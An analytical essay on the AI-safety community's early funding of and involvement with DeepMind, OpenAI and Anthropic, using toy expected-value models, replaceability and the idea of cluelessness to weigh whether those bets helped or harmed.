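# What early support for AI labs teaches about today's AI safety bets

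## What safety supporters gave DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and what they expected

Since about 2010, people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have helped start and sustain some of the companies that build it. They put money into DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, sat on boards, took jobs there and encouraged others to do the same. Broadly, they hoped that powerful AI would be safer if people who took the danger seriously helped build it. They still disagree about whether this approach worked. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe one camp that sees OpenAI and Anthropic as far more concerned about risk than competitors such as Meta. Another camp blames the same two companies for doing the most to speed up AI and doubts that their safety research makes up for it.

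The people having this argument belong to the safety community, the funders, researchers and organizations whose main aim is to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. They are arguing about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable general AI models. All three have grown enormously. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI research groups, in 2023. OpenAI raised money in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to the bdnews24 report *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Anthropic went public the same month at about $1.5 trillion, in an offering that WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) describes as the biggest in history.

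Sign uncertainty, a term that comes up throughout the dispute, means not knowing whether an action does good or harm on balance. A donor to a malaria charity may be unsure whether it will save ten lives or a hundred but still be confident that it will save some, while a donor to an AI lab may not be confident that the donation will do more good than harm.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the action. Campos and Schiff give the example of a research grant. If ten other teams are already doing the same work as the grantee, they might have reached her results anyway, in which case the grant achieved much less than her findings suggest.

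### DeepMind

DeepMind began in Britain in 2010 and was, by Campos and Schiff's account, the first company with the stated mission of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system more capable than humans at any cognitive task. Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to hasten AGI, but the institute turned to AGI's dangers in 2005. DeepMind's earliest help from the safety community came when Yudkowsky introduced two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Peter Thiel, MIRI's lead donor. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor.

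Yudkowsky also won over Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had made his fortune from Skype. Tallinn was a sceptic until the two men spent four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco airport in March 2009, he told Semafor in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). He later backed DeepMind and sat on its board.

Popular accounts tend to overstate Tallinn's stake in DeepMind. In a comment on the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he objected that he had not invested in the company's first funding round, the Series A. His investment fund joined the Series B and Series C and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. A stake that small carries little weight in a shareholder vote, but his board seat gave him a more direct way to be heard.

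Tallinn told Semafor that his philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care". The reasoning is roughly that a promising AI company will sell its shares to somebody. If the buyer worries about catastrophe, an indifferent investor doesn't get those shares or the access that comes with them, and the company has at least one owner who will raise the subject. Tallinn said this in 2023, when he already considered the strategy a failure, so it is better evidence of how he remembered his motives than of what he expected when he invested.

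### OpenAI

For OpenAI there is a much better record, because the main safety-minded donor published its reasons when it made the grant.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Elon Musk among its founders. Tallinn offered to pay for safety research there and met regularly with Dario Amodei, one of its leading researchers, but Semafor reported that he put no money in. The large contribution came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that directs the giving of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free...* (2025).

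In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million, at $10 million a year for three years. This was general support, so OpenAI did not have to spend it on safety. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this grant instead.

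Open Philanthropy thought that general support would probably do some good on its own, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It wanted to be close to an organization in industry that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed leading researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fitted this description. Open Philanthropy argued that such organizations would be essential for creating places to do technical safety research, making concern about AI risk respectable, and shaping policy discussions if transformative AI looked near. It also expected to learn about the field and get to know top researchers through a partnership.

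Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), careful study of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. He also hoped to connect OpenAI with outside groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied threats to human survival.

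Open Philanthropy knew that the size of the grant would surprise people, and gave several reasons for it. It was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence over events than any organization that worked only on reducing risk. It also distrusted plans that reached more than ten years ahead, and preferred a relationship useful in many possible futures to a bet on one line of research. And since OpenAI had other substantial funding, the grant would not leave it overly dependent on one donor.

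The $30 million grant was a bet on access, and Open Philanthropy planned to review the result each year. It would ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or what Open Philanthropy thought, whether OpenAI was still among the leading research groups, and how far the two organizations agreed about risk. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI appeared to be "a significant positive force" for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping to make it one. The second condition allowed for renewal even if OpenAI was not yet doing good on balance, which is a large concession for a grant of this size. Open Philanthropy counted OpenAI's leading position in the grant's favour, and its write-up does not discuss whether the money might bring dangerous AI closer.

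Open Philanthropy also disclosed its close ties to OpenAI. Amodei and Paul Christiano, another OpenAI researcher, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy's judgment that OpenAI and DeepMind were the organizations to be close to rested "in large part" on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI. The advice was therefore not independent, but that doesn't make it wrong, and OpenAI did become one of the leading labs.

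### Anthropic

In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei and five colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that they left partly because they thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety. They wanted to build advanced models rather than run a purely theoretical institute. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, they thought leading on safety required this, because some dangers can only be studied in a system capable enough to show them.

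In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced a Series A of $124 million to fund computationally intensive research into large AI systems that people could steer, interpret and rely on. Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Moskovitz, James McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Amodei said that the company expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term", but described the longer-term goal as building and deploying more capable systems.

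The Estonian business paper Äripäev reports a valuation of $623 million in that round (*Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini*, 2025). If that figure includes the new money, the investors together bought about a fifth of the company. Tallinn's share is not public.

He later said he had doubts from the start. He told Semafor that a safety-focused company was great to have, but that it was also "proliferation", since one more competitor might push the others to move faster. Instead of taking a board seat himself, he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy, to represent his worries.

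In 2022 Anthropic, which then had around 40 people, announced a Series B of $580 million, nearly five times the size of its previous round. The money was for "large-scale experimental infrastructure" to study and improve the safety of large models. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. The other two investors named in the announcement, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, were senior figures in Bankman-Fried's businesses.

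An FTX subsidiary paid $500 million in October 2021, months before Anthropic announced the round, according to the court filing that Unchained reported. If all of it counted towards the Series B, as seems likely from the sums, FTX supplied about 86 percent of the round. Its class B shares gave it a financial stake in Anthropic but no voting rights, as a CoinDesk report on Cryptonewz (2024) noted.

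Bankman-Fried's reasons are harder to document than Open Philanthropy's, since Anthropic quoted only its own founders in the announcement. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to find where money or work does the most good and that supplies much of the safety community's funding and staff. He had promised to give away much of his fortune, so he may have invested both to support a safety-minded lab and to earn money for later giving. The terms of the investment are consistent with either purpose.

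FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Anthropic kept the money, and the shares passed to FTX's bankruptcy estate. Later funding rounds diluted the stake to about 7.8 percent of Anthropic by January 2024. The estate then arranged to sell most of the shares for $884 million. The largest buyer was a company with ties to the government of Abu Dhabi, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*.

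| Lab and date | Supporter and sum | Terms | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, before 2014 | Jaan Tallinn's fund; sum not public | About 1% of the company; Tallinn on the board | To displace investors who did not care about the danger |
| OpenAI, 2017 | Open Philanthropy, $30 million over three years | Grant for general support; board seat for Holden Karnofsky | Partnership, with a voice in safety and governance |
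| Anthropic, 2021 | Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and others, $124 million | Shares | Research on steerable, interpretable and robust large models |
| Anthropic, 2021–22 | FTX, $500 million, in connection with a $580 million round | Shares without votes | Infrastructure for safety experiments on large models |

The purposes in the table for the two Anthropic rounds are the company's and not necessarily the investors'. The sums were large for a young company, but Anthropic's public offering and the private share sale alongside it later raised more than $107 billion, roughly 150 times the two early rounds combined.

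### Support other than money

The safety community's most valuable contribution outside of announced funding may have been people. Campos and Schiff report that Amodei and Christiano were both at the dinner where the plan for OpenAI took shape, and that each later led its safety team. Amodei and Christiano also helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which brought AI safety to mainstream machine-learning researchers. But skilled staff also do other work, and Semafor's sources described Amodei as a key figure in advancing the language models that eventually became ChatGPT.

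Career advice also sent people to the labs. 80,000 Hours, a charity that grew out of effective altruism and advises people on careers with a large social benefit, listed openings at leading labs on its job board. To someone in their twenties who worried about AI, working at a lab could look like the obvious way to help, and it paid well.

Labs have recruited from the movement too. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. That was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab combined, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Karnofsky, who is now married to Daniela Amodei, also works at Anthropic.

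Safety supporters also gave the labs public approval. In 2017, Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us", which told donors and job-seekers who trusted its research that OpenAI was a respectable place to send money or work. It also expected the famous lab to bring some respectability to the unfashionable subject of AI risk. Tallinn gave Anthropic similar approval in 2023, perhaps without meaning to, when he called it far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen. In the same interview, he doubted that anyone should be building such AI systems.

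No one has good figures for any of this. Grant records give dates and amounts, but nobody recorded how many engineers joined a lab because a funder they admired had praised it, or what those engineers would have done otherwise.

### The bets being made now

The safety community still has to decide whether to support organizations that could either help or harm safety. Some of these organizations have direct links to the early labs. After leaving OpenAI, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which incubated METR, an evaluation organization. Evaluation organizations test AI models from outside the labs for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. Some of this work is moving inside the companies through embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with continuing access to a lab's staff, systems and unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* notes, from the prospectus for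 Anthropic's share sale, that the company has committed to admitting them whatever its competitors do. Such access might expose a danger in time for someone to act on it, but it might also give a lab an undeserved reputation for caution.

Safety-branded startups sell products or research that they present as reducing AI risk, and they need customers, who may well be the labs. Some new labs also give safety as their reason for existing, as Anthropic did in 2021. The best known is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded in 2024. Safety researchers still have to decide whether to accept seats on lab boards, as Karnofsky did in 2017, in the hope that a vote and inside information justify the endorsement their presence gives the lab.

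## Why it is hard to tell whether a bet helped or harmed

Supporters of the early labs mostly talked about influence, while their critics mostly talk about acceleration. Comparing the two requires a common unit, such as percentage points of catastrophic risk. A simple model does this:

*net effect = (chance that influence works × risk it removes) − (months of acceleration × risk added per month)*

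Suppose a donor thinks that a board seat has a 20 percent chance of changing how a lab behaves, and that the change would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, say from 10 percent to 9.5. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10 points. The donor also expects the money to bring dangerous AI three months closer, and thinks that each lost month of preparation adds 0.04 points of risk, or 0.12 points in total. On net, the bet would raise the expected risk by 0.02 points, so the donor should keep the money. But if the board seat has a 30 percent chance of working, the expected benefit rises to 0.15 points and the bet would lower the expected risk by 0.03 points.

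The verdict changes at 24 percent, and nobody can reliably tell a 20 percent chance from a 30 percent chance on a question like this. Small changes to the other guesses also change the verdict.

| Assumption changed | Benefit | Cost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Influence has a 30% chance of working | 0.15 | 0.12 | +0.03 |
| Influence removes 0.7 points of risk | 0.14 | 0.12 | +0.02 |
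| Acceleration is two months | 0.10 | 0.08 | +0.02 |
| Each month adds 0.03 points | 0.10 | 0.09 | +0.01 |

These figures are invented, and the real uncertainty is much wider. One person might estimate that an early grant sped up AI by a few days, and another by a year. The model also omits factors such as the good that AI might do by arriving sooner and the chance that someone else would have supplied the money.

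The benefit and the harm also tend to rise together. A board seat at a leading lab is worth more than one at a minor lab, but money for a leading lab probably also speeds up AI more. The model should therefore count OpenAI's leading position, which Open Philanthropy saw as a reason for its grant, as increasing both the benefit and the harm.

The threat a donor has in mind matters even more, because it changes several numbers at once. Suppose the main danger is that nobody knows how to align very capable AI, and that finding out will take years of research. A lost month might add 0.08 points, and better behaviour by one lab might remove only 0.3. With the same 20 percent chance and three months, the net effect is −0.18. If alignment is fairly easy and the main danger is a careless leading lab, a lost month might add only 0.01 points and a more careful lab might remove 0.8, for a net effect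 of +0.13.

Informed people move between such views. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. If every risk figure in the model fell by the same proportion, the net effect would shrink but keep its sign. However, Dalrymple's new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment, so on his new view more alignment research could prevent at most 8 percentage points of extinction risk, compared with up to 50 on his old one. Losing a month of alignment research therefore matters much less to him, while some reasons for wanting influence over a lab, such as preventing misuse that falls short of extinction, remain as strong as before.

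Some people dispute that acceleration is harmful. They worry about an overhang, meaning unused room for fast progress, such as spare computing power. They argue that if developers use up that room early, later progress will be slower and safer, which would make acceleration a benefit. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, is very suspicious of this argument in *What just happened?* (2026). He recalls safety researchers using it to defend speeding up whichever part of AI they happened to work on.

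### Why a bigger bet does not help

A donor who is unsure only about the size of a benefit can reasonably give more, because a larger gift does more good whether the benefit is large or small. This reasoning fails when the donor doesn't know whether the bet helps or harms. If effects grow in proportion to the money, a bet ten times as large as the one above has a net effect of −0.2 or +0.3, and the donor still doesn't know which. Giving less doesn't solve the problem either, because it reduces the possible good along with the possible harm.

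Spreading the money over many bets helps only if the mistakes in them are unrelated. A donor who underestimates how much harm a lost month does will repeat that mistake with every lab they fund.

In this example, better information is worth more to the donor than a larger grant. Suppose the donor thinks a 20 percent and a 30 percent chance of influence are equally likely. Funding the lab without finding out which is right has an expected value of +0.005 points, the average of −0.02 and +0.03. If the donor could find out first, and fund the lab only if the chance was 30 percent, the expected value would be +0.015, three times as much. But donors often learn how much influence they have only after they have given the money.

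### Cluelessness

Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves asks how anyone can choose actions by their consequences when most of those consequences are unpredictable, and she distinguishes a simple form of the problem from a complex one.

Her example of the simple form is helping an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes other people's journeys, which changes which children they conceive, and one of those children may have a descendant who becomes a murderous dictator. Such effects do not fade with time or neatly cancel out. If each one is an independent step of equal size up or down, the typical distance of their total from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps. But it is equally plausible that refusing to help would lead to the dictator. The two possibilities cancel in the expected value, so a person deciding whether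 to help can ignore them.

The complex form arises when there are real reasons to expect one action to have better long-run effects, real reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves gives the example of a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. The standard estimate of its value counts the deaths it prevents among children under five. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious, unresolved arguments over whether that is good or bad. This effect could be larger than the one the estimate counts. A donor can't simply assign each side a probability of one half, because the arguments on the two sides aren't symmetrical in the way the dictator stories are.

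Support for an AI lab fits the complex form well. There are specific reasons to think a safety-minded investor makes a lab more careful, and specific reasons to think the same investor makes AI arrive sooner. These are different kinds of argument and rest on different evidence.

One response is to act on a best guess. On this view, a rational person settles on probabilities by whatever means and picks the action with the highest expected value, and any discomfort that remains is just a feeling. Greaves allows that this view may be correct. In the worked case, a donor whose best guess is 25 percent gets an expected value of +0.005 and so should fund the lab.

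The practical objection to this response is that the people making the guess often want a particular answer. Ngo points out that the future could go in so many ways that a clever person can nearly always find a scenario in which their own work helps. When the verdict depends on a few percentage points, a job offer or an invitation to join a board could easily shift their guess by that much.

The other response is to prefer actions that look good on every reasonable guess. Greaves explores a related idea in which a person holds a range of probabilities instead of a single number. If the reasonable guesses for influence run from 15 to 35 percent, the net effect of funding the lab runs from −0.045 to +0.055. On the most permissive rule she considers, an option is acceptable unless some other option beats it on every guess in the range, so both funding and refusing are acceptable. On the strictest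 rule, an option is acceptable only if no other option beats it on any guess, so neither is acceptable.

A third option could be a small research grant worth +0.01 on every guess. This always beats doing nothing, so even the permissive rule excludes doing nothing. The rule still allows funding the lab, because that would be the best option if influence were likely to work. A donor who always picks the small grant therefore needs the further principle that a reliable gain is better than a larger possible gain that might turn out to be a loss.

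Ngo gives a reason to accept something like that principle. He compares clever arguments for speeding up AI to an investor's promise to ride a stock market bubble and sell just before it bursts. The promise could be sound, but the outcome depends on what many other people do at the same time, and people can very easily fool themselves. He doesn't trust himself or almost anyone else in the field to judge such cases.

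But people can also fool themselves about which actions are robust. In 2017 Open Philanthropy thought that general support for OpenAI would probably do some good even without the partnership, which many of its critics would now dispute. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. If that is right, a donor who moves money from AI labs to a supposedly safer cause may be clueless there too.

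### What three past cases can show

This model suggests that judging early donors by what happened to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic will often give the wrong answer. If the chance of influence was 30 percent, funding the lab was a good bet, but it would still fail seven times in ten, and each failure would leave nothing but the 0.12 points of added risk. If the chance was 20 percent, funding the lab was a bad bet, but it would still work one time in five.

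Suppose an observer thinks a bet's chance of success is equally likely to be 20 percent or 30 percent, and then sees one bet fail. The probability of failure is 80 percent on the first view and 70 percent on the second, so the observer's confidence in the 20 percent view rises from 50 percent to about 53 percent. Three independent failures would raise it only to about 60 percent. The observer would learn little from more than ten years of history, even if they could tell whether each bet had failed.

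DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic aren't independent cases. Tallinn invested in two of them. Sam Altman proposed OpenAI to Elon Musk partly so that someone other than Google, which owned DeepMind, would build AGI first, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Staff and research ideas also moved between the labs. Ngo recounts how Geoffrey Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind and helped persuade it to take large language models seriously, and how Jan Leike moved the other way in 2021. Safety researchers at all three labs worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and helped turn language models into usable chatbots. If that work was a mistake, the three labs didn't make it independently. People also study these labs because they became enormous, so lessons from them may not fit a bet on a company that stays small.

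The verdict on a grant can depend heavily on luck, as it does with the OpenAI grant. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days. Critics cite his return as proof that the board seat Open Philanthropy obtained in 2017 achieved little. One defender of the grant replied that, judging by prediction markets, Altman could plausibly have stayed out, and that the critics would then be praising the grant's effect on governance. That is a fair point about the quality of the original decision. Still, the board had less power than it seemed to have, because it couldn't make the dismissal last, and this is useful to know before seeking a similar seat.

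The outcome of AI development is also still unknown. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough for the higher stakes that come with the new capabilities. If AI turns out well, people will still disagree about whether the labs' safety work was the reason or the danger was never that great, and if it turns out very badly, there may be no one left to assess the bets.

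The biggest gap in the evidence is what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), a reply to Ngo, tries to work out what the safety community could have done instead. One possibility is a joint promise by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to stop at an agreed level of capability. But other companies were close behind. On an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines results from many tests into one score, Meta's Llama 3.1 was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024. A year later Grok 4, from Musk's xAI, matched OpenAI's o3. A promise that bound only three labs might have let companies that cared less about safety take the lead.

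This is a serious objection to the joint promise, but it is weaker evidence that the early bets made no difference. Musk co-founded OpenAI before he founded xAI. Ngo calls the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 one of the events that most accelerated AI, because it drew many billions of dollars into the field. Meta and xAI might have started later or spent less without OpenAI. But Ngo rejects the journalist Karen Hao's claim that large language models could only have come from OpenAI, since computing power was getting cheaper for everyone. Anyone imagining an alternative history therefore has to guess what both the rivals and the safety community would have done.

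### The argument over the overall verdict

In March 2026 a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) restarted the argument with *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The post encouraged more people to take up field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people who might work on AI safety. The grantmaker's team gave away more than $150 million for this in 2025. The post acknowledged that field-building can do harm, for example by giving power to people who make things worse. But the grantmaker's best guess was that groups focused on catastrophic risk had done far more good than harm, even counting the damage from Sam Bankman-Fried.

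An objector replied that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, products of field-building. The objector thought that field-building has probably been strongly net negative so far if these labs are counted, but wasn't sure the labs should be counted.

Another participant found that verdict plausible but not obvious. If the labs count because they grew out of the safety community, they said, so should everything else that grew out of it. That includes a long public record of concern about the problem and one of the few places where people now look for ideas about what to do. These benefits could outweigh the harm from speeding up AI. A third participant went further and argued that the world would be worse off without the movement, because AI would have arrived anyway, perhaps not much later, and people would have understood the danger less well.

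It is fair to hold claims of benefit and harm to the same standard, but doing so makes the benefits as hard to establish as the harms. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says that the field would not have grown nearly as much without deliberate effort. Its main evidence is Coefficient Giving's survey of several hundred people. In the 2023 edition, 60 percent of respondents listed a programme or organization that Coefficient Giving was supporting among the four biggest influences on their careers. Coefficient Giving found some of these respondents through the organizations whose influence it was measuring, and it warns that the answers may be skewed. It also funds 80,000 Hours. More importantly, some respondents worked at AI labs. The survey is decent evidence that field-building changes careers, but a career at a lab could count as a benefit or a harm.

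Some people also doubt that the movement was necessary for its apparent achievements. A self-described outsider on the forum page *The AI people have been right a lot* argues that any company that wants a reliable product has good reason to look for rogue behaviour in its models. The outsider also suspects that Australia's plans for an AI safety institute owed more to worries about deepfake pornography and jobs than to people campaigning about extinction risk. Critics apply the same reasoning to the movement's apparent harms when they say that investors would have funded DeepMind anyway.

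Ngo complains that the safety community set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities and did the reverse. One response is that capabilities were much easier to advance, especially when AI systems were weak, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to inspire some people to build it. On this view, a poor ratio of safety progress to capability progress doesn't prove that anyone chose badly, because a better ratio may not have been possible. Another part of the response is that the people inside the labs who shared the community's concerns may have been too few to win a fight over strategy.

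It's a good defence against the charge of incompetence, but it gives little reassurance to anyone considering a similar bet. If capabilities are easier to advance than safety, a donor who funds both should expect more progress on capabilities. Ngo doesn't say that the acceleration was bad for the world, because he doesn't think he can reliably reason about consequences on that scale. He is more confident that people who repeatedly produce the opposite of what they promised shouldn't be trusted with great power.

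Current funders may not need an overall verdict. They can't undo the founding of OpenAI, but they can choose which kinds of field-building to support. The participant who asked for consistent accounting expects good results from work that helps people understand what is happening, and bad results from work that sends people where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power. The Coefficient Giving post also recommends judging projects one by one. One of its defenders argued that new field-building will probably speed up AI much less than it did in the past, because so much other money is now going into AI. That could make a similar project a better bet today even if the original was a mistake.

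People disagree about how to learn from the OpenAI grant. One critic argued that it was so obviously bad in advance that objective outsiders should re-examine every major decision its makers had taken part in. Someone else proposed a blameless post-mortem, which looks for the causes of a failure without accusing anyone. Hospitals and airlines developed this practice because people hide mistakes when they expect punishment. An inquiry into the grant would need the cooperation of the people who made it, and investigators who start by assuming bad faith may never discover that their assumption was wrong.

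Opponents answered that the comparison with hospitals and airlines fails because a company that holds a blameless inquiry still has authority over its staff, while large funders are accountable to almost nobody. They added that a ban on blame can hide whose judgment was poor. Both sides could still agree on which evidence to look for. Objections that people raised in 2017 would be better evidence about the original decision than objections they thought of after ChatGPT's release. An inquiry could start with Open Philanthropy's answers to the questions it had set for its yearly reviews.

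## Whether the money would have come anyway

A donor who gives an AI lab $10 million may speed it up much less than an extra $10 million would, because the lab might have raised most of the money elsewhere. Replaceability, written *r*, is the share of a contribution that others would have supplied anyway. If *r* is 0.9, others would have supplied $9 million of the $10 million, so the donor has added only $1 million to the lab's budget. On this reasoning, the donor is responsible for (1 − *r*), or a tenth, of the acceleration that $10 million buys.

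The donor may still keep all of the influence, since a board member who fears a catastrophe will use the seat differently from one who doesn't. A donor who buys shares also keeps all of the returns. The donor in the earlier example expected 0.10 points of benefit from influence and 0.12 points of harm from acceleration. If *r* is 0.9, the harm falls to 0.012 and the net effect rises from −0.02 to +0.088. The bet looks good for any *r* above about 17 percent.

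The argument only works if influence is harder to replace than money. If another safety-minded investor would probably have taken the seat, the donor has added little influence as well as little money. For example, if Tallinn had not invested in Anthropic's first round, Moskovitz might have had some of the same influence. If 90 percent of both the money and the influence would have been replaced, the benefit is 0.01 and the harm is 0.012, so the bet is slightly harmful again.

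It also matters what the other investors do with the $9 million they didn't get to invest. If they buy shares in a rival lab, their money speeds up that lab instead.

### Ten investors and one lab

Suppose ten safety-minded investors each put $10 million into a new lab that interests nobody else. If one of them dropped out, the other nine would each add $1 million, and the lab would have $99 million instead of $100 million. Each investor can truthfully say that the lab would exist without them and that others would have replaced 90% of their money (*r* = 0.9). If each therefore takes responsibility for only $1 million, together they account for $10 million. Nobody takes responsibility for the other $90 million or for the lab's existence, even though the lab wouldn't exist if all ten had stayed out.

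Each of the ten has correctly worked out what happens if they alone withdraw, but people who share advisers and read the same arguments tend to invest or withdraw together. Tallinn has said that his investment policy is correlated with those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tallinn co-founded to reduce large-scale risks. Investors whose decisions are correlated in this way have some reason to choose as if they were deciding for the whole group.

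The answer then depends on who the replacements are. If ordinary venture capitalists would have supplied $90 million after all ten withdrew, *r* is 0.9 for the group too, and the original argument still holds. So a funder who says that someone else would have paid should be able to name the replacement and check that they aren't justifying their own funding the same way.

### Tallinn's view of his own investments

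Tallinn's plan to displace "money that doesn't care" assumed that indifferent investors would otherwise have bought the same shares. By 2023 he had put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, according to Semafor. In *I invest in AI. It's the biggest risk to humanity*, Tallinn writes that he kept investing in AI companies to have "a voice of concern from the inside". He had a role in the talks that led Google to promise DeepMind an ethics board as a condition of the sale. He considers that a partial success, though he says the board ultimately failed. He also found that the companies' constraints limited what sympathetic people inside them could do.

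In April 2023 he told Semafor that "Plan A failed". The Future of Life Institute had just called for a six-month pause in frontier development, and he was disappointed that Anthropic and the other labs he had funded did not sign. He complained about people who were concerned in private but avoided taking any public step to deal with the problem.

He described a failure of influence, and replaceability can't make up for that. If the donor in the example turns out to have no influence, a high *r* still leaves a small harm of 0.012 points. Only the good the donor does with the profits could then justify the investment.

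Tallinn returned to the subject in 2025, in a public exchange with a critic. He was certain that Anthropic could have started up and raised as much money without him and Moskovitz, perhaps at a better valuation. He said that prominent AI founders have no trouble finding money, and that in most alternative histories venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies founded by people from OpenAI. His impression was that the founders didn't want the venture capitalists' profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy.

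The critic accepted that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture capitalists even in 2021, before ChatGPT, but still thought the safety community should have coordinated to stop another AGI company from starting, even if that meant alienating its founders and losing both influence and profits.

Tallinn knows far more about that round than any outsider, but a high *r* also excuses him. His account of the founders' motives counts slightly against his claim, because people who wanted to keep venture capitalists at a distance might have started later or with less money without safety-minded investors. If those investors helped them start even a few months earlier, they caused some acceleration. The next round didn't test his claim, since most of that money probably came from Bankman-Fried, another supporter of effective altruism.

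He doesn't claim to have settled the matter. In the same exchange he said that sign uncertainty comes up repeatedly in debates over grants at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he does much of his giving. Of his investment in Anthropic, he said only that a world in which he had declined to invest doesn't look obviously better to him, and that the difference may not be visible yet.

In April 2026 Tallinn told the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu that Demis Hassabis had for a while planned to build a comfortable lead at DeepMind, then stop and use the lead to work on safety. Tallinn said the plan stopped working once OpenAI, and then Anthropic, xAI and others, entered the race. So his defence of the Anthropic investment rests almost entirely on the claim that Anthropic would have entered anyway.

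### What an investor adds besides money

The critic also objected that investing in a company looks like endorsing its existence, and makes it socially harder to criticise the company later. Tallinn agreed that this was a real drawback. Another potential investor had stayed out largely to avoid signalling approval, and Tallinn himself had hesitated and talked it over with Yudkowsky. He also thought it plausible that safety-minded investors helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he wasn't sure.

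A venture capitalist can replace a donor's cash but not this kind of approval. Suppose a quarter of the 0.12 points of harm, or 0.03, comes from engineers who joined because they trusted the donor's judgment. That harm wouldn't have happened without the donor. The remaining 0.09 shrinks to 0.009, so the total harm is 0.039, more than three times the figure that counts only money. The bet still looks good if influence delivers the full 0.10 points, but it fails if influence delivers less than about two-fifths of that.

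Tallinn's own record gives little support to the idea that investing silences people. He kept calling for a pause, and he told Hsu that he turned down an Anthropic board seat because he thought the conflict of interest would interfere with his work at the Future of Life Institute. Someone with less money or standing might find it harder to speak up. By turning down the seat, Tallinn also gave up some of the influence that was supposed to justify investing. He told Hsu that each stakeholder has had less say as Anthropic has grown, and that he played no direct part in its decision to hold back its Mythos model.

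As a partial remedy, the critic proposed that investors publish their concerns about a company before they put money in. Engineers thinking of applying would know what to watch for, and the public could hold the executives to account later. Publishing would also create a dated record of what an investor believed at the time, and almost no such record exists for the early bets on DeepMind and Anthropic. A founder with plenty of willing investors could refuse anyone who insisted on publishing, but a founder who wants a safety-minded investor for credibility has a reason to accept it.

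Tallinn replied that worries about a startup doing net harm are extremely rare, and that he couldn't remember a case outside AI. That explains why investors have no habit of publishing such concerns, but it isn't much of a reason for AI investors not to start doing so.

### Investing in AI to pay for safety

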